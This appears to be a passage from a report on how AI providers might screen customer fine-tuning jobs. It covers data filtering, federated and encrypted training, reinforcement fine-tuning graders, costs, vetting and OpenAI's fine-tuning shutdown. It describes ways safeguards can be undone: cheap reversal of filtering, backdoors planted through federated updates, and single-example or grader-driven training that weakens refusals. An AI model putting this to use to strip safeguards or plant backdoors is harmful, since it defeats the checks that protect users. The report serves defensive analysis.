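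They also estimate that reversing the filtering in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained would cost less than $100. This is compatible with AISI's "ten times" figure, because the defences in that comparison cost almost nothing to undo. Neither estimate includes the work of finding suitable data or the skill needed to use it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes filtering as something that slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it.

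In the protein study, the researchers trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the ESM-2 models their design was based on. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. The tests measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that restricting a small amount of data could limit what models learn about it. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) were less optimistic in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that some of the knowledge filtered out of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was still present in its hidden states.

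Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher quoted in The Irish Times, warns that filtering may also have a side effect, because a model that has never seen dangerous material may fail to notice when somebody is using it for a malicious purpose.

### When the provider receives only updates

Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to pool their patients' records. *Federated learning*, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, lets them keep the records where they are. A central server sends the current model to every participant. Each trains its copy on its own data and returns only the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes:

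Δθ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δθₖ

Here Δθₖ is the change from participant k, nₖ is the number of rows that participant used, and n is the total number of rows. The server adds the average to the model's weights and starts another round.

The server can't scan the rows, but it could apply one participant's update to a copy of the model and run a safety evaluation on the result. It could also use the gradient of a known harmful example to estimate whether the update makes harmful answers more likely. Testing every update from 1,000 participants over 100 rounds would take 100,000 evaluations, so the server would probably test a sample and compare the rest with one another. That comparison might flag a children's hospital because its patients differ from everyone else's, and miss a harmful update that resembles the others. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single participant could plant a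 backdoor in the shared model.

Updates can reveal something about the data behind them, so some systems hide the updates as well. In *secure aggregation*, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that the true updates are 3, 5 and 4. The first and second participants share the number 7, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 5. The server receives

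3 + 7 + 2 = 12,  5 − 7 + 5 = 3,  4 − 2 − 5 = −3

The total is still 12, but the individual messages no longer show what anybody contributed. The server can test only the combined model, and if that model fails, the server can't tell whose data was responsible. Participants could scan their own data and report the result, but a malicious participant could lie.

### Confidential and encrypted training

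Some customers want to use a provider's computers without letting the provider read their data. Processors that support *confidential computing* hold the data in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read. They also produce a signed statement of which program is running, which the customer can check before sending the decryption key.

A scan is still possible under this arrangement. The program that both sides approve could include a moderation classifier that reads the rows inside the protected memory and releases only a pass or fail. The provider could then refuse openly harmful files, but its staff couldn't check a flagged row for a classifier mistake. They also couldn't rescan the file later with a better scanner unless the customer agreed.

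*Homomorphic encryption* is more restrictive, because the provider calculates with encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could in principle handle any calculation, but the method is still too slow for training large language models. A provider could run a classifier on the encrypted rows, but only the customer could decrypt the result. If the trained weights also stayed encrypted, the provider couldn't test the model either. It would know little beyond the customer's identity and the size of the job.

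### When the model writes its own training text

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts without the responses the model should learn. The customer also supplies a *grader*, a rule or program that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the service has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average score

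J(θ) = E[R(u, a)]

where u is a prompt from the file, a is an answer that the model writes with its current weights θ, and R is the grader's score.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about the biggest ocean, three plain and one sarcastic. A grader that rewards sarcasm scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. A common version of the method subtracts the average score, 0.25, which leaves −0.25 for each plain answer and 0.75 for the sarcastic one. Training then makes sarcasm more likely and plain answers less likely. If the grader rewarded plain answers instead, the same file would train the model to answer plainly.

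OpenAI automatically screens both the training and test prompts when the job starts. This can catch openly harmful prompts, but it can't show what the model will learn, because that depends on the grader. There may also be very little to screen. In the Microsoft experiment, reinforcement training on one example weakened the safeguards of 15 models.

The provider can examine the grader. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, graders can compare text, get a score from another model, or run up to 256 KB of the customer's own code without internet access. A provider could give the grader a set of refusals and a set of harmful answers and check which it scores higher. This should expose a grader that directly rewards harm, but it could miss one that rewards something innocent, such as thoroughness, and weakens refusals as a side effect. Microsoft is also testing graders that run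 on a remote server. With these, the provider may see only the scores, and the customer could change the scoring rule partway through the job.

The model's answers can also be inspected once it has written them. Microsoft shows customers the prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint so that they can stop a job if the grader is rewarding the wrong thing. The provider could use the same records for a safety check, but it would have to consider the grades along with the text, because training makes a harmful answer less likely if it gets a low grade. Checking only the early answers could also miss a change that appears later in training.

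OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a model a task it never gets right, because there is no good answer to reward. This limitation should help the provider when a model always refuses a harmful task, but models rarely refuse every time.

Other services let the customer control the training loop. With Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, the customer's program sends commands to calculate gradients, update the weights or generate text at each step, so the provider never has a complete file to scan before training. The provider can record the batches as they arrive and look for patterns across them, but the model may have learned a pattern by the time it is clear. The text alone may also not show what the model is being taught, because a customer who chooses the training objective can make a response more or less likely. Testing checkpoints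 is more informative, but the provider has to do it before the customer downloads the weights.

### Too much to read, or too specialised to judge

OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 prompts in a reinforcement fine-tuning job. If the model writes eight answers to each, and an answer with its reasoning averages 2,000 tokens, one pass through all 50,000 prompts produces 400,000 answers and 800 million tokens.

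Having another model read every answer is affordable. A language model performs about two calculations per weight for every token it reads, so an open-weight model with 70 billion weights would need about 1.1 × 10²⁰ calculations. Maiwald and colleagues use a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a processor common in AI data centres, and their other assumptions imply that it performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour. This would therefore take one processor about 93 hours and cost about $370. A provider that paid for a leading model at, say, $5 per million tokens would spend $4,000 on the reading alone.

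According to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning at $100 per hour of training and did not charge for time spent on safety checks. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. Screening with the cheaper reader would add little to the cost of a job that size, but the more expensive one could nearly double it.

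Expert time is harder to find. If the reading model flags 1% of the answers for a specialist, that is 4,000 answers. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, for a single job.

The specialist may not know what to look for either. A chemist can recognise instructions for making a poison, but few people can look at a protein sequence and say what it would do. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent also misjudged a harmless protein file. Testing the finished model doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, because no benchmark yet connects a protein model's scores with biological risk, as Maiwald and colleagues note. Guerra says in the RAND interview that a model's answers are only one small step towards an attack, and that it is very hard to test how much they would help with the whole process.

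A provider can still ask where specialist data came from. Maiwald and colleagues built their filters using the organism that a public database listed for each protein, then searched for similar sequences, so they did not have to decide whether any particular protein was dangerous. A provider could use the same approach to set aside files that contain material from restricted organisms. It would catch known sequences and their close relatives, but not a new design that resembles neither. It would also set aside vaccine developers' files, so somebody would have to check who the customer was.

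### Vetting customers and limiting the models

OpenAI made reinforcement fine-tuning available only to organisations that had verified their identity. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that somebody on the account had to upload photographs of an identity document and of their face, and that the author's application succeeded immediately. A check like this makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it gives little evidence of what a new customer intends to do.

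The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trusted access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, and that they also monitor account behaviour. A provider could vet customers similarly before accepting a fine-tuning job it can't screen, by asking what the model is for, who will use it, and whether the organisation has a legitimate reason to hold the data. Vetting is most useful against malicious customers, and doesn't help when someone has tampered with an honest customer's data or when a file of harmless examples weakens the model's refusals.

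The provider can also restrict which models customers may train. A model that knows little about a dangerous subject does less damage if it stops refusing harmful requests, but it may also be less useful to honest customers. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini generally but of GPT-5 only by invitation. It doesn't give a reason, so the restriction may have nothing to do with safety. For open-weight models, the equivalent is to withhold the weights. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company withholds versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

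### OpenAI's closure and the services that remain

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages, and the models that customers have already trained will close soon afterwards. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a fine-tuning job can't start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
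| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all models fine-tuned from them |

A customer who starts a job at the last opportunity will therefore have little more than a week to use the fine-tuned model, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity for longer. Reinforcement fine-tuning ends earlier in practice, because o4-mini was the only model that supported it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions.

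*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave customers reasons unrelated to safety for the shutdown: newer models follow instructions much better, prompting them is cheaper and faster, and fewer uses now require fine-tuning.

Other managed services still offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Sawers listed Google's Vertex AI for Gemini models and Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft's Foundry still offers some of the OpenAI models that OpenAI is withdrawing. Under a schedule that Microsoft updated in February 2026, customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires the base model, and can use the fine-tuned models for another year.

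Customers who leave OpenAI for one of these services will have their jobs checked under another provider's rules. Those who move to open-weight models may have no provider to check them. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. Voss sees most companies giving up fine-tuning to work on prompts and tools instead, while a few train models more than ever, using their own specialists and processors. If Voss is right, providers will scan a shrinking share of all fine-tuning.
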